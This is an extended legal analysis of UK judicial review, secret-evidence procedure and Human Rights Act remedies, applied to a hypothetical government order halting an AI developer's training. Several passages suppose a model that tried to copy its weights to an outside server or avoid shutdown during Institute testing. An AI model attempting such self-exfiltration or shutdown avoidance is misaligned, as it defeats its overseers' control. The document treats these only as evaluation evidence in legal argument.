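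### The ban on Palestine Action

The most recent major case on proportionality and national security is still undecided. On 20 June 2025 the campaign group Palestine Action released a video of two people trespassing at the RAF Brize Norton air base and said it had defaced two military aircraft there. The Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, decided that day to ban the group under the Terrorism Act 2000, which lets her ban an organisation she believes is "concerned in terrorism". The Act's definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property for a political cause. Both Houses of Parliament approved the ban, and it took effect on 5 July. Belonging to the group or inviting support for it became a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison.

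Huda Ammori, one of the group's founders, sought judicial review, relying on freedom of expression and on freedom of assembly under Article 11. In February 2026 the Divisional Court ruled in her favour for two reasons.

One concerned the Home Office's published policy, which listed five factors for deciding whether to ban a group and said that the Home Secretary could also consider "other factors". Keenan and Smith (2026), in *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action*, explain that the court read this to mean factors about the particular need to ban that organisation. Cooper had relied heavily on the extra powers a ban would give the police, which would be a reason to ban any group. The court held that she had therefore departed from her policy, so the interference was not "prescribed by law". A restriction that fails this requirement breaches Article 10, however good the reasons for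 it.

The court also thought the ban disproportionate. Officials had assessed only three of Palestine Action's 385 actions over five years as terrorism. The judges held that the group's terrorist activities had not yet reached the level, scale and persistence that would justify such a serious interference with free speech.

On 15 June, five Court of Appeal judges reversed both rulings in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026). They held that the policy did not limit what the Home Secretary could consider, and then decided proportionality afresh. The Divisional Court had concentrated on past acts of terrorism, but the Court of Appeal considered everything the group did and what it might do next. It put most weight on the future threat, which it thought the Home Secretary was best placed to assess. It also relied on a manual advising secret cells on how to damage buildings without detection, and on evidence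 that the group's actions were becoming more serious.

Ammori suggested several milder measures, including ordinary prosecutions and civil claims by the businesses that the group attacked. The Court of Appeal answered that prosecutions generally come after the crime and do not disrupt the organisation behind it. It also did not think ministers had to leave private companies to protect themselves at their own expense. A minister could similarly argue that prosecuting or suing an AI developer after its model had escaped would do little good, and that relying on a voluntary promise by the company would leave the public's safety in private hands.

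The court acknowledged that the ban might have been a borderline decision but said this did not reduce the latitude due to the Home Secretary. That weakens the case of a developer whose best argument is that the evidence is finely balanced.

The developer would still have a better case than Palestine Action in some respects. In that group's case, the court could point to three incidents that officials had assessed as terrorism and to a record of escalating damage. In the example there has been no escape, so the forecast would rest on much less evidence. The court also stressed that Palestine Action worked in secret and had revealed little about itself. A developer could avoid that criticism by opening its records to the AI Security Institute.

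Ammori's complaint that nobody had consulted the group before the ban also failed. The Court of Appeal applied *Bank Mellat* but held that the Terrorism Act impliedly excluded any duty to consult, because it provides a procedure for lifting bans afterwards but none for consultation beforehand. The judges also thought it would be surprising if a Home Secretary had to consult an organisation she believed was actively involved in terrorism. A lawful AI company is a much more natural body to consult. The government might argue that Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act excludes consultation because it deals with emergencies. That argument is stronger for regulations covering the whole industry than for a direction to one company.

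In July the Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal only on Articles 10 and 11. It refused permission on the policy point (*R (on the application of Ammori)*), so the Court of Appeal's reading of the policy stands. If ministers ever publish a policy on when they will halt AI training, a phrase such as "other factors" would probably give them wide discretion.

Five judges heard the case on 4 and 5 November 2026. Ammori's barrister, Raza Husain, argued that the ban did not come close to being proportionate "even allowing appropriate deference" to the Home Secretary. He said Palestine Action was the first of 98 banned organisations to be proscribed solely for serious damage to property. Sir James Eadie, for the Home Office, replied that the Court of Appeal had applied "long-standing, settled, and orthodox" principles (LBC's *Fewer than 1% of Palestine Action demonstrations met definition of terror*).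 The judges then heard further arguments in private and reserved their decision, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026), and the ban remains in force until they rule.

Two of the five judges, Lord Reed and Lord Sales, were in the *Shvidler* majority, so a sharp turn away from deference seems unlikely. If Ammori wins, it may be because of the ban's effect on thousands of peaceful protesters, and that reasoning would do little to help a company ordered to stop AI work. If she loses, ministers will cite the ruling in later cases about security and proportionality, including any about AI.

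### Why the bank won when others lost

A strong right helps a challenge, as the Scottish churches' case shows, but it is neither necessary nor enough to win. Bank Mellat won with a property claim, while Ammori has so far lost with claims about speech and assembly.

The length of the measure does not explain these outcomes either. Bank Mellat won against a direction that could last up to a year before the Treasury had to renew it. Shvidler and L1T lost, although the freeze on Shvidler's assets had no end date and L1T had to sell Upp permanently. After those cases, a judge will not find a 30-day halt shocking. A developer would do better to challenge the second or third renewal.

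The singling out of one bank mattered most, but only because the other Iranian banks were similar in the relevant respect. Ammori also argued that the government had treated her group worse than Just Stop Oil, Extinction Rebellion and an animal rights group that had caused about £1 million of damage. The Court of Appeal said those other groups were not comparable because officials had not assessed any of them as concerned in terrorism. A developer would therefore have to show that a rival's model was dangerous in the same way as its own. The same number of chips or similar scores on general tests would not be enough if only one of the models had tried to copy its own weights. The developer may not be able to prove the comparison, because the Institute's results for the rival's model are probably confidential.

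A prior hearing matters partly because it improves the government's reasons. If the Treasury had asked Bank Mellat for its views, the bank would have asked why its competitors could stay in London, and officials would have had to find an answer or drop the direction. In Ammori's case, officials had considered in March 2025 whether they could target only part of Palestine Action, and the police had advised on why existing offences were inadequate. The Court of Appeal could therefore see that the Home Secretary had thought about less intrusive measures.

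The Treasury lost even though both Houses had approved its direction, because it had not explained why it singled out one bank. Courts give weight to Parliament's support, as they did in *Dolan*, but the minister still needs a reason that applies to the particular company.

A developer that learned of a halt order, even an hour before it took effect, should write to the minister at once. It should ask which other laboratories have similar models and why they can continue, and propose a specific milder order. If the minister ignored the letter, the judge would see from the file that the questions had gone unanswered. A good reply would at least let the company know that it was probably going to lose.

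## Secret evidence and technical evidence in court

The minister in the example gave the company a summary of the assessment and kept part of it secret. In court, the minister must show the company the secret part, defend the order without it, or ask the judge to read it in a hearing the company cannot attend.

### What the minister has to tell the court

In an ordinary civil claim, each side must hand over documents that damage its own case. A claimant in judicial review normally has to rely instead on the government's duty of candour, which obliges ministers to explain fully and accurately how they reached a decision, including facts that weaken their case. Sir John Donaldson, a senior Court of Appeal judge, said in 1986 that judicial review should proceed "with all the cards face upwards on the table", because the public authority starts with most of the relevant information.

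An official usually explains the decision in a witness statement and attaches the main documents. The company would expect to see the AI Security Institute's assessment, the advice to the minister and any note comparing the halt with milder measures. If something is missing, the company can ask the judge to order disclosure of particular documents. In *Tweed* (2006), a case about restrictions on a parade in Northern Ireland, the House of Lords said judges should be more willing to order disclosure when they have to decide whether a measure is proportionate. The company could therefore obtain documents through its property claim that it might not get through an irrationality claim.

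The company would owe the court candour about its own test results too, particularly if it asked a judge to suspend the order urgently.

A minister can withhold state secrets from the company without breaching the duty of candour, but must tell the court that material is being withheld and use one of two procedures to withhold it.

### Taking the secret out of the case

Public interest immunity is the older procedure. A minister certifies that disclosing a document would harm the public interest, and the judge weighs that harm against the harm that withholding it would do to a fair trial. Judges once treated the certificate as conclusive. After the submarine Thetis sank during sea trials in 1939, killing 99 men, their families sued the builders and asked for the plans, but the House of Lords accepted the Admiralty's refusal to disclose them. Since *Conway v Rimmer* (1968), judges have been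 able to read the documents and decide for themselves, although they rarely overrule a minister on national security.

If the judge upholds the claim, neither side can use the document and the judge must ignore it. For example, if the minister relied on five test reports and two are secret, the minister would have to defend the order with the other three.

The procedure works badly when nearly all the evidence is secret, because the minister may be unable to justify the order and the company may be unable to prove that anything was wrong with it. A chief constable faced this problem after refusing to renew a shotgun certificate. He claimed immunity for the material behind his decision, but the Crown Court judge would not let him rely on it in secret, so he took the dispute to the Divisional Court (Lloyd's Law Reports' *R (The Chief Constable of Cambridgeshire Police) v Crown Court at Peterborough*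 (2026)). Immunity can also exclude secret material that would have helped the claimant, such as a memo in which one of the Institute's scientists doubted the results.

### Letting the judge read it

In *Al Rawi* (2011), brought by former Guantánamo Bay detainees, the Supreme Court held that judges could not invent a secret procedure for an ordinary civil trial. Parliament then created one, the closed material procedure, in the Justice and Security Act 2013. Under this procedure, the judge can rely on evidence that one side never sees. The High Court, the Court of Session and the appeal courts above them can use it, including in judicial review.

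The minister must consider claiming immunity before applying for a declaration under section 6 of the Act. To grant it, the judge must find that the case involves material whose disclosure would damage national security, and that a closed procedure is in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice. The company can also apply, and sometimes should, because a closed procedure would keep the doubting scientist's memo in the case.

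After the declaration, the judge reviews the material and decides what the minister may withhold. If disclosing a document would damage national security, the Act requires the judge to let the minister withhold it. Unlike in an immunity claim, the judge does not balance secrecy against fairness at this stage, but must consider ordering a summary. If the judge refuses permission, the minister can still withhold the document but may have to abandon the point it supports. The main hearing then takes place partly in open court and partly without the company, and the judge may write a closed judgment as well as a public one.

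### The special advocate

A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded party's interests in the closed hearings. The government's Law Officers appoint the advocate, but in practice the excluded party chooses who it is. The advocate argues for more of the material to be disclosed and challenges whatever stays secret.

The company would not be the special advocate's client and could not give instructions. After reading the secret material, the advocate cannot discuss it with the company without permission. The company can still write to the advocate, but normally gets no reply. This would be a serious handicap in an AI case, where a barrister might need an engineer to explain why a log entry was harmless. Special advocates have also told Parliament that in practice they cannot call their own evidence. For a fair hearing, the judge would have to make sure the advocate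 had help from a security-cleared technical expert.

Special advocates depend on a support office inside the Government Legal Department, which also represents ministers. The office is supposed to work separately, but an incident in January 2026 showed how that separation can fail. Rachel Toney was a special advocate for a Guantánamo detainee who alleged that British intelligence had been complicit in his torture. She had been using secret papers from an earlier case to argue successfully for wider disclosure. While she was out, department staff went to her chambers, took the papers and her notes from a safe, and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. One of the staff belonged to the team defending the claim. The day before, a lawyer at MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had written about possibly reporting her to her professional regulator.

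Mr Justice Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office*, found that the staff had not acted unlawfully and declined to find that the intelligence officers had an improper purpose. But he said there had never been any basis for suggesting that Toney had acted improperly, and called the opposing team's presence at her safe "glaringly inappropriate". She got her papers back under a court order of 6 February, 17 days after losing them. In a challenge to a 30-day halt on AI work, a delay of that length would last more than half as long as the halt itself.

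Under the same judgment, a special advocate who had seen a rival laboratory's test results in earlier litigation would need permission from the court, or from whoever supplied the results, to use them for this company. But the advocate could press the minister to disclose them in the new case. This might be the company's only way to show, as Bank Mellat did, that the government had left similar businesses alone.

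### How much the company must learn

In *AF (No 3)* (2009), nine Law Lords considered control orders, which restricted where suspected terrorists could live and whom they could meet. They held that a controlled person must learn enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions, even if the disclosure would damage national security. If the government would not disclose that much, it could not rely on the allegations. Lord Hoffmann thought the Strasbourg ruling behind this decision was wrong, but accepted that it bound the court.

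The Supreme Court required less disclosure in *Tariq v Home Office* (2011). Kashif Tariq was an immigration officer who lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin during an investigation into a plot to blow up airliners. He claimed the Home Office had discriminated against him. The court held by eight to one that he had no right to the *AF (No 3)* minimum, because he was seeking damages and the state was not restricting his liberty.

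A halted developer falls between these cases. Its best precedent is an earlier ruling in Bank Mellat's litigation. In 2010 the Court of Appeal applied *AF (No 3)* to the Treasury's direction and held that the bank must be told enough to refute the essential allegations as far as possible, not merely deny them. The government would reply that the ruling predates *Tariq*, and that a month without one training run is much less severe than exclusion from the UK financial market.

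A court would probably still apply *AF (No 3)* if the order stopped most of the developer's business. Unlike Tariq, who chose to sue for damages, the developer would need the court to lift a direct ban on its work. This is less certain for a short order against a large company with many other products.

The choice of standard matters a great deal because there is probably no intermediate level of disclosure. In March 2026 Chamberlain ruled that *AF (No 3)* did not apply to a solicitor's challenge to the police's seizure of his phone at a port. *Policing Disclosure* (Tan, 2026) explains that he also rejected an intermediate level. Where the *AF (No 3)* minimum does not apply, the court must prevent any disclosure that would damage national security, according to *Solicitor representing Hamas refused AF3 disclosure* (2026) by 3 Raymond Buildings, the chambers of a barrister who acted for the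 police.

If the developer were told, for example, that "on 3 November the model tried to send its weights to an outside server", its engineers could check the logs for that day, but they would have nothing to investigate if it were told only that "the model showed concerning behaviour in testing".

### What the secret judgment added in *Bank Mellat*

Governments can overestimate how much their secret evidence matters. The High Court judge in *Bank Mellat* heard closed evidence and wrote a closed judgment, but did not say that this evidence had decided the proportionality question (UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*). When the case reached the Supreme Court, the Treasury wanted the justices to read the closed judgment.

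The Supreme Court decided by six to three that it had the power to hold a closed hearing, but its president, Lord Neuberger, said the justices were not yet persuaded that one was necessary (UK Human Rights Blog's *Historical first as Supreme Court boots Iranian bank out of secret hearing* (2013)). The Treasury insisted, and the court held its first closed hearing. In *Bank Mellat (No 1)* (2013), Lord Neuberger wrote that the hearing had been pointless, because nothing in the closed judgment could have affected the court's reasoning. New Law Journal's *Iran bank wins sanctions case* reports that appeal courts should now go into closed session only if someone has "convincingly demonstrated" a genuine need.

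A developer could use this experience to ask the minister which issue the secret material would help the judge decide. If the dispute is about whether the Act allows the order or why a milder measure would not work, the material may well not help. If it is about what the model did in a classified test, the judge will probably need to read the results.

### When MI5 gave false evidence

The deference described in *Begum* assumes that officials tell the court the truth. In the case about the BBC and the alleged MI5 agent, an MI5 deputy director, Witness A, falsely stated in January 2022 that the agency had neither confirmed nor denied to the BBC that the man was an agent. MI5's head of communications had confirmed it to a BBC journalist, Daniel De Simone, over several phone calls in June 2020.

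The special advocates were suspicious and asked who had spoken to De Simone and whether anyone had taken notes. MI5 answered that nobody had made notes, which was almost certainly false, and that it had no policy requiring them, which was false. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees MI5's use of agents, also came to believe that MI5 had confirmed the man's role, but MI5 persuaded his office otherwise. The truth came out in late 2024 because De Simone had recorded one of the calls.

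In *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*, the Lady Chief Justice and two other judges found that MI5 had given false evidence to three courts, and that its own investigations were too flawed to rely on (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025). The investigators had never asked De Simone for his account. The judges said that security assessments deserve respect only to the extent that courts can have "confidence without reservation" in how officials prepare and present them.

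They also set out how officials should give evidence on behalf of an institution. A witness who reports what colleagues know must name them (in closed evidence if necessary), have them confirm the relevant passage, and say whether records exist and whether anyone has tested their account. If a senior civil servant told the court that "the Institute found" an attempted escape, the company could insist on knowing which tester found it and whether anyone had repeated the test.

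A further investigation by Sir John Goldring found "serious and systemic failures" (IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, 2026). He concluded that the officer who made the calls had lied to colleagues (LBC's *Britain’s top spy chief should face contempt proceedings*). MI5's lawyers had assumed that everyone contributing to its statements understood the duty of candour, and had not explained it to them. MI5 had also misled the tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, and the tribunal called for unannounced inspections to check whether public bodies were telling the truth (Centre for Women’s Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s judgment on MI5’s false evidence*, 2025).

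On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest, though police could still pass any evidence of a crime to prosecutors (The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026)). In *Spies and judges*, Green called the decision "remarkable and depressing". He was unconvinced by the argument that a fine would divert money from fighting terrorism, because courts routinely fine water companies, which could otherwise spend the money on preventing pollution. He accepted that the court could not simply adopt another investigator's disputed findings.

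The case gives a judge good reason to ask for test logs instead of accepting an official's description of them. But a developer should not expect a judge to start by doubting the AI Security Institute, which had no part in the false evidence. The injunction against naming the agent stayed in place despite that evidence, though the BBC had not asked the court to lift it. There may also be little time to ask for logs. On what the judges called a "highly expedited timetable", the main hearing began 34 days after Witness A signed the statement, and MI5's answers to the special advocates' detailed questions arrived only five days before it.

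### What the experts may say

A judge reviewing a halt order would have to understand model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The parties might disagree about how the testers set up the task, how they scored it, or what the result implies about the model outside the laboratory. Expert evidence on these questions has a restricted role in judicial review because the judge is not deciding who is right about the science.

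The High Court set out the rules on expert evidence in the *Law Society* case (2018), about a cut in fees for criminal defence solicitors. An expert can explain technical terms that the judge needs to understand. An expert can also point out a technical mistake in the government's reasoning, but only if the mistake is plain once explained. If competent experts still disagree about it, the claimant has not shown that the decision was irrational. The Law Society won partly because an economist's evidence helped expose a serious flaw in the official cost estimate.

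Suppose the Institute reports that the model tried to copy its weights in 12 of 400 test runs. If the developer's expert showed that six of the 12 were duplicate records of the other six, the judge could see the error without settling a dispute about AI. But the expert might argue that the test was unrealistic because the testers told the model to avoid shutdown by any means. The Institute could reply that someone might give a released model the same instruction. A judge would probably regard that as a reasonable disagreement and defer to the minister, as they would on a rival forecast of when models will be able to escape.

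The property claim allows more scope for expert evidence, because the judge has to decide whether the order is proportionate, as in the tobacco packaging case. Even then, judges in judicial review normally work from written statements and accept the government's account of disputed facts unless the documents contradict it. They can order cross-examination but seldom do. A developer that thought an Institute tester was mistaken would have to explain early why the judge could not settle the point on the papers.

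The company's most useful evidence would be the model's original logs, with a statement from an engineer who had worked on them. An independent evaluator's attempt to repeat the Institute's test would carry more weight than an opinion from someone the company had paid to read the papers. The company should also file whatever it told the Institute before the order, since officials already had that information when they advised the minister. If it has new results, it should send them to the minister and ask for the order to be lifted. A refusal would be a fresh decision, which the company could challenge using those results as evidence. It should do this once, not after every experiment, because judges dislike rolling claims.

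Trade secrets are easier to protect in court than state secrets. The judge can hear part of the case in private, or set up a confidentiality ring, which lets only named lawyers and experts see certain documents. These measures would suit the developer's training methods, and perhaps a rival's test results if nothing in them endangered security. A confidentiality ring is much less likely to work for classified material. In 2026 the High Court refused one to a former senior military officer who was challenging his exclusion from secret hearings of the Afghanistan inquiry (Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan*).

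### When the secret is about the company's own model

It would sometimes be absurd for a minister to keep evidence about a model secret from the people who built it. If the Institute had only read logs that the company supplied, showing them to the company could hardly damage national security.

The minister might have good reasons to keep evidence secret. It might have come from an employee who secretly warned the authorities. A classified test might show how to break into a power station, or might stop working if the developer learned its contents and trained the model to pass it. In each case, the company might know more than anyone about the event but be unable to explain it without seeing the evidence.

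De Simone was in that position. He knew what MI5 had said to him because he had been on the phone. The special advocates could have met him before they read the secret material, but afterwards they needed permission to ask him about it. MI5 then argued that its account must be right because the BBC had not contradicted it, although De Simone had never seen the answers MI5 gave in secret. A minister could similarly tell the judge that the company had never denied an escape attempt, even though nobody had mentioned it to the company.

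The company should therefore give its special advocate a long technical briefing before the advocate opens the closed file. It should explain how the model connects to outside servers, which automatic backups copy the weights, what known bugs look like in the logs and which engineers have access. An advocate who does not know that a backup was scheduled could mistake it for an escape by the model.

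The judge could let the advocate ask the engineers neutral questions, such as which programs normally contact a certain server, without revealing why the answer matters. The judge could also appoint an assessor, a specialist who advises the court on technical matters, as judges have long done in shipping cases. The assessor would need security clearance and could not work for the company, the Institute or a competitor. Most experts in the field work for one of those, so finding an assessor within 30 days might be difficult.

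## What a court can do: quash regulations, but only declare Acts incompatible

If a judge decides that the halt breaches the company's right to its possessions, the judge can normally quash the regulations that imposed it, and the company can restart its training run immediately. A halt imposed by an Act of Parliament stays in force despite such a ruling, because the Human Rights Act 1998 protects Convention rights without letting judges overrule Parliament.

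### Reading an Act to fit the Convention

Under section 3 of the Human Rights Act, courts must read all legislation compatibly with Convention rights "so far as it is possible to do so". This can take them well beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. In *Ghaidan v Godin-Mendoza* (2004), a man wanted to take over his late male partner's tenancy. The Rent Act 1977 protected someone who had lived with the tenant "as his or her wife or husband", and the House of Lords read those words to include him. But the judges said they could not give an Act a meaning that contradicted one of its basic features.

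The Court of Appeal faced that limit in *International Transport Roth* (2002), when haulage companies challenged a penalty scheme in a 1999 Act. The scheme made hauliers pay £2,000 for every stowaway in a lorry and let officials hold the lorry until the haulier paid. A majority of the court held that this breached the hauliers' rights to a fair hearing and to their possessions. The court could not fix the breach by interpreting the Act differently, because that would have meant designing a different scheme.

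Section 3 would help an AI developer most if a new Act gave the minister a choice. If the Act said that the minister "may" direct a developer to stop training, a judge could read it as allowing only proportionate directions and then quash a disproportionate one. But if the Act itself ordered a named laboratory to stop all work for 30 days, a judge could not read it as an order to lock the weights and let the research continue.

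### What a declaration does for the winner

If a court cannot interpret an Act compatibly with Convention rights, section 4 lets the High Court, the Court of Session and the courts above them make a declaration of incompatibility. The hauliers got one, and Parliament changed the penalty scheme later that year. Until Parliament acts, the declaration "does not affect the validity, continuing operation or enforcement" of the Act. It also does not bind the parties to the case. A developer that restarted its training run after winning a declaration would still be breaking the law.

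The government has no legal duty to respond, as the Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025) confirms. In practice it has usually done so. The report counts 63 declarations between October 2000, when the power came into force, and the end of July 2025:

- Higher courts overturned 13 of them on appeal.
- Parliament had already amended the law in 5 cases.
- Ministers answered 11 with remedial orders, and another 16 led to other new legislation.
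- The government dealt with 1, about prisoners' right to vote, through various measures.
- The remaining 17 were still unresolved.

The last figure looks worse than it is because nine of the 17 declarations came from a single dispute, over an Act about crimes committed during the Troubles in Northern Ireland. But the government can be slow, and was still considering its answer to a May 2021 declaration more than four years later. If a developer won a declaration against a 30-day Act, the Act would almost certainly expire before anyone amended it. The declaration would be more useful if ministers wanted to renew the halt, since they would have to ask Parliament to repeat something a court had just found to breach human rights.

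Section 10 lets a minister amend incompatible legislation by remedial order, without a new Act, if there are compelling reasons and any appeals are over. Normally the minister must put a proposal before Parliament for 60 days and then a draft order for another 60. In an urgent case, the minister can make the order first, but it lapses after 120 days unless both Houses approve it. The order can apply to past events, so it could in theory help a developer whose halt had already ended. But only the government can start this process, and after fighting the case, it would probably feel no urgency about compensating the developer.

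Northern Ireland is a partial exception to the rule that courts cannot disapply an Act. Under the Windsor Framework, part of the UK's withdrawal agreement with the European Union, the UK promised that Brexit would not reduce certain rights in the 1998 Belfast Agreement. Courts in Belfast relied on this promise to disapply parts of the Troubles Act. According to the Ministry of Justice, the Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in October 2025. An AI developer in Belfast would struggle to use the same argument, because the promise has little to do with a company's chips and model weights.

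### When an Act leaves the minister no choice

Section 6 of the Human Rights Act makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with a Convention right. Public authorities include ministers, regulators and courts, but not Parliament. Failing to propose a law does not count as an unlawful act, so nobody could use section 6 to make ministers introduce an AI Bill.

The section 6 duty does not bind an authority that could not have acted differently because of an Act. If an AI Act said that the minister "must" stop any training run above a certain amount of computing power, the minister would not breach section 6 by obeying it, however disproportionate the result. The company could ask only for a declaration that the Act is incompatible with Convention rights. If the Act said "may", as the steel Act of 2025 does, the choice would be the minister's, and a court could quash it. Ministers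 therefore have some reason to ask Parliament for a duty instead of a power, although a duty would also stop them from making exceptions.

The exception also limits damages. Under section 8, a court can award them only for an act that section 6 makes unlawful, so a company halted by an Act that left the minister no choice gets none. Even if the minister had a choice, the court must first consider the other remedies it has granted and be satisfied that damages are necessary. It must also follow the principles of the European Court of Human Rights, whose awards tend to be modest. That court's awards in all UK cases in 2024 totalled €36,454, although there were very few cases.

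A business that can prove a large loss can still have a large claim. After Bank Mellat won in the Supreme Court, it sued the Treasury for more than £1 billion, and the two sides settled in 2019 on confidential terms. A developer could not claim the profits it had hoped to make, because A1P1 does not protect them. It would also need to win on Convention rights, because a finding that the minister lacked the power or acted unfairly does not by itself entitle anyone to damages.

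### The prerogative Order in Council

Section 21 of the Human Rights Act defines primary legislation to include an Order in Council made under the royal prerogative, although Parliament never votes on such orders. If ministers used one to impose a halt, it would have the same protection as an Act against a claim based on Convention rights.

The company could try to avoid this result by challenging the decision to make the order, arguing that section 6 applies because no Act forced ministers to make it. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would leave section 21 with very little effect. The company would do better if the Order in Council only gave a minister the power to stop training, as the one in the GCHQ case gave Margaret Thatcher power over civil servants' conditions. The minister would then have a choice about using the power, and would have to use it compatibly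 with Convention rights. A letter from a minister relying on the prerogative would not be primary legislation.

The order would have no such protection against the ordinary grounds of review. The House of Lords established this in *Bancoult (No 2)* (2008), a case about the Chagos Islands, whose inhabitants Britain had removed to make way for an American military base. In 2000 Olivier Bancoult won a ruling against the law that kept the islanders out, and the government said it would not appeal. It later decided that resettlement was not feasible and that it still wanted the territory for defence. In 2004 the Queen made two Orders in Council that stopped the islanders from returning.

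All five judges agreed that they could review the orders, though ministers had argued that no court could question them. The Law Gazette's *Abuse of power* records one of the ministers' reasons, that an Order in Council for a colony was primary legislation and as unchallengeable as an Act of Parliament. According to the law report in New Law Journal, Lord Hoffmann accepted that a prerogative order was primary legislation in one sense, since the power to make it did not come from any other law. But an Act is beyond challenge because an elected Parliament passed it, and ministers alone make a prerogative order. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court cited the case as authority that courts can review such orders, in a dispute about the Channel Islands.

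Bancoult still lost by three to two. The majority thought ministers could reasonably put defence and the cost of resettlement first. The law blog Head of Legal described the case as one that "turned on its own facts", which seems right about the result. The judges were deciding whether people could live on remote islands beside a foreign base, so the result is little guide to how a court would treat a laboratory in Cambridge. The rule about jurisdiction is general, however, and an AI company could use it to argue that the prerogative does not cover its work or that an Act has displaced the prerogative. If the company won on either point, the judge could quash the order without considering Convention rights.

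### Regulations and the frozen bank accounts

Subordinate legislation has neither kind of protection. The closest precedent for quashing it in a national security case is *Her Majesty’s Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others*, which the Supreme Court decided in January 2010. The Treasury had frozen the assets of suspected terrorists under two Orders in Council of 2006. These were made under the United Nations Act 1946, not the royal prerogative. The Act let the government make whatever orders were "necessary or expedient" to carry out certain decisions of the UN Security Council.

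The first order let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism, with no time limit. The suspects could hardly spend anything without permission, and their families suffered too. The Security Council had required states to freeze terrorists' assets but had not said that suspicion was enough. The judges unanimously quashed the order. They applied the principle of legality, which Dolan later invoked unsuccessfully, and held that the general words of the 1946 Act did not authorise such a severe measure. They also examined the order more closely because Parliament had almost no part in making it.

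The second order automatically froze the assets of everyone on a UN list, and those people could not challenge their listing in court. The judges quashed that part of the order by six to one. Lord Brown dissented because he thought the unfairness came from the UN resolutions themselves.

The court denied that it was overruling Parliament and said its judgment "vindicates the primacy of Parliament, as opposed to the Executive". A developer could make the same argument against a direction under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. If Parliament has given ministers a general power to make companies take steps for national security, a judge may want clearer words before letting ministers use it to close a research laboratory. The argument would be weaker against emergency regulations, because the Civil Contingencies Act explicitly allows bans and confiscation and requires an early vote in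 Parliament.

Lord Rodger, one of the judges, thought the 1946 Act would have authorised an equally severe order if the order had been short-lived and Parliament had replaced it as soon as possible. His view would help a minister defend a 30-day halt imposed while ministers prepared a bill, which would be much closer to the order he described than an open-ended freeze would.

### Ignoring a regulation that breaches rights

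A court can sometimes stop a regulation from taking effect without quashing it. The UK Supreme Court's *RR v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2019) concerned the "bedroom tax", a cut in housing benefit for tenants with a spare room. The tenant, RR, lived with his severely disabled partner. They needed separate bedrooms because of her disabilities and medical equipment, but the regulations allowed only one bedroom for a couple, so the council cut his benefit by 14%.

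In an earlier case, the Supreme Court had found that this rule discriminated against couples like them. The government changed the rule from April 2017 but not for earlier years. It argued that councils and tribunals had to keep applying the old rule to earlier claims, and that the claimants should sue for damages instead.

Lady Hale, for a unanimous court, rejected this argument. Section 6 is part of an Act, and she wrote that "subordinate legislation is subordinate to the requirements of an Act of Parliament". A council or tribunal must therefore disregard a regulation that would make it breach someone's Convention rights, unless an Act requires the breach. The council had to calculate RR's benefit without the 14% cut.

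The same reasoning would apply to emergency regulations that halted AI work, because section 30(2) of the Civil Contingencies Act treats them as subordinate legislation. If prosecutors charged the company's managers with continuing research, the managers could argue in the magistrates' court that the ban breached the company's rights and that the court had to ignore it. They would have a criminal conviction if they were wrong, so obeying the order and seeking judicial review is much safer.

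Lady Hale recognised that a court may be unable to disregard a provision if nobody can tell how the rest of the scheme should work without it. A court could easily disregard a ban on research, because the company can then resume its work. Finding a remedy would be harder if the regulations breached A1P1 only because they offered no compensation. A judge could not decide how much every halted developer should receive and who should assess it, and would probably quash the regulations or award damages in the individual case.

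This table sets out the remedies for each of the four legal forms. "Ordinary grounds" means illegality, irrationality and procedural unfairness.

| Instrument | Ground | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Parliament | Ordinary grounds | Nothing |
| Act of Parliament | Convention rights | Interpret it compatibly if possible; otherwise declare it incompatible, leaving it in force |
| Prerogative Order in Council | Ordinary grounds | Quash it, if the subject is one that courts can review |
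| Prerogative Order in Council | Convention rights | Interpret it compatibly if possible; otherwise declare it incompatible, leaving it in force |
| Emergency regulations and other subordinate legislation | Ordinary grounds | Quash them |
| Emergency regulations and other subordinate legislation | Convention rights | Quash or disregard them, and perhaps award damages, unless an Act requires the breach |
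| Minister's direction under an Act | Ordinary grounds | Quash it |
| Minister's direction under an Act | Convention rights | Quash it and perhaps award damages, unless the Act left no choice |

### Quashing an order later, or only for the future

A judge who finds a halt order unlawful may still worry about the immediate effects of quashing it. In *Ahmed*, the Treasury feared that banks would release the suspects' money before Parliament could pass a replacement law. The Treasury therefore asked the Supreme Court to delay quashing the first order by eight weeks and the relevant part of the second by six.

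In a second *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* judgment, on 4 February 2010, the court refused by six to one to suspend the quashing order. Lord Phillips accepted that judges could suspend such an order, but said that doing so would not make the freezes lawful, because they had been void from the start. The Treasury wanted the delay only because banks would wrongly think they still had to hold the money, and he would not help with something "designed to obfuscate the effect" of the court's judgment.

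Lord Hope dissented. He saw every reason to keep the money frozen until Parliament replaced the orders, which it was likely to do soon. The court had no detailed information about how much money was in the accounts or how much harm its release would do. He thought this uncertainty strengthened the case for waiting, as the damage might be impossible to reverse.

His argument would be even stronger in an AI case, because locking down a model in Britain would not contain it once it had copied itself abroad, whereas a bank can refreeze any money still in an account.

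The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 now lets judges in England and Wales act on that concern by suspending a quashing order until a later date. During the suspension, the law treats the minister's order as valid, which answers Lord Phillips's objection because nobody has to be misled. But when the suspension ends, the quashing normally applies retrospectively, making the order unlawful from the beginning.

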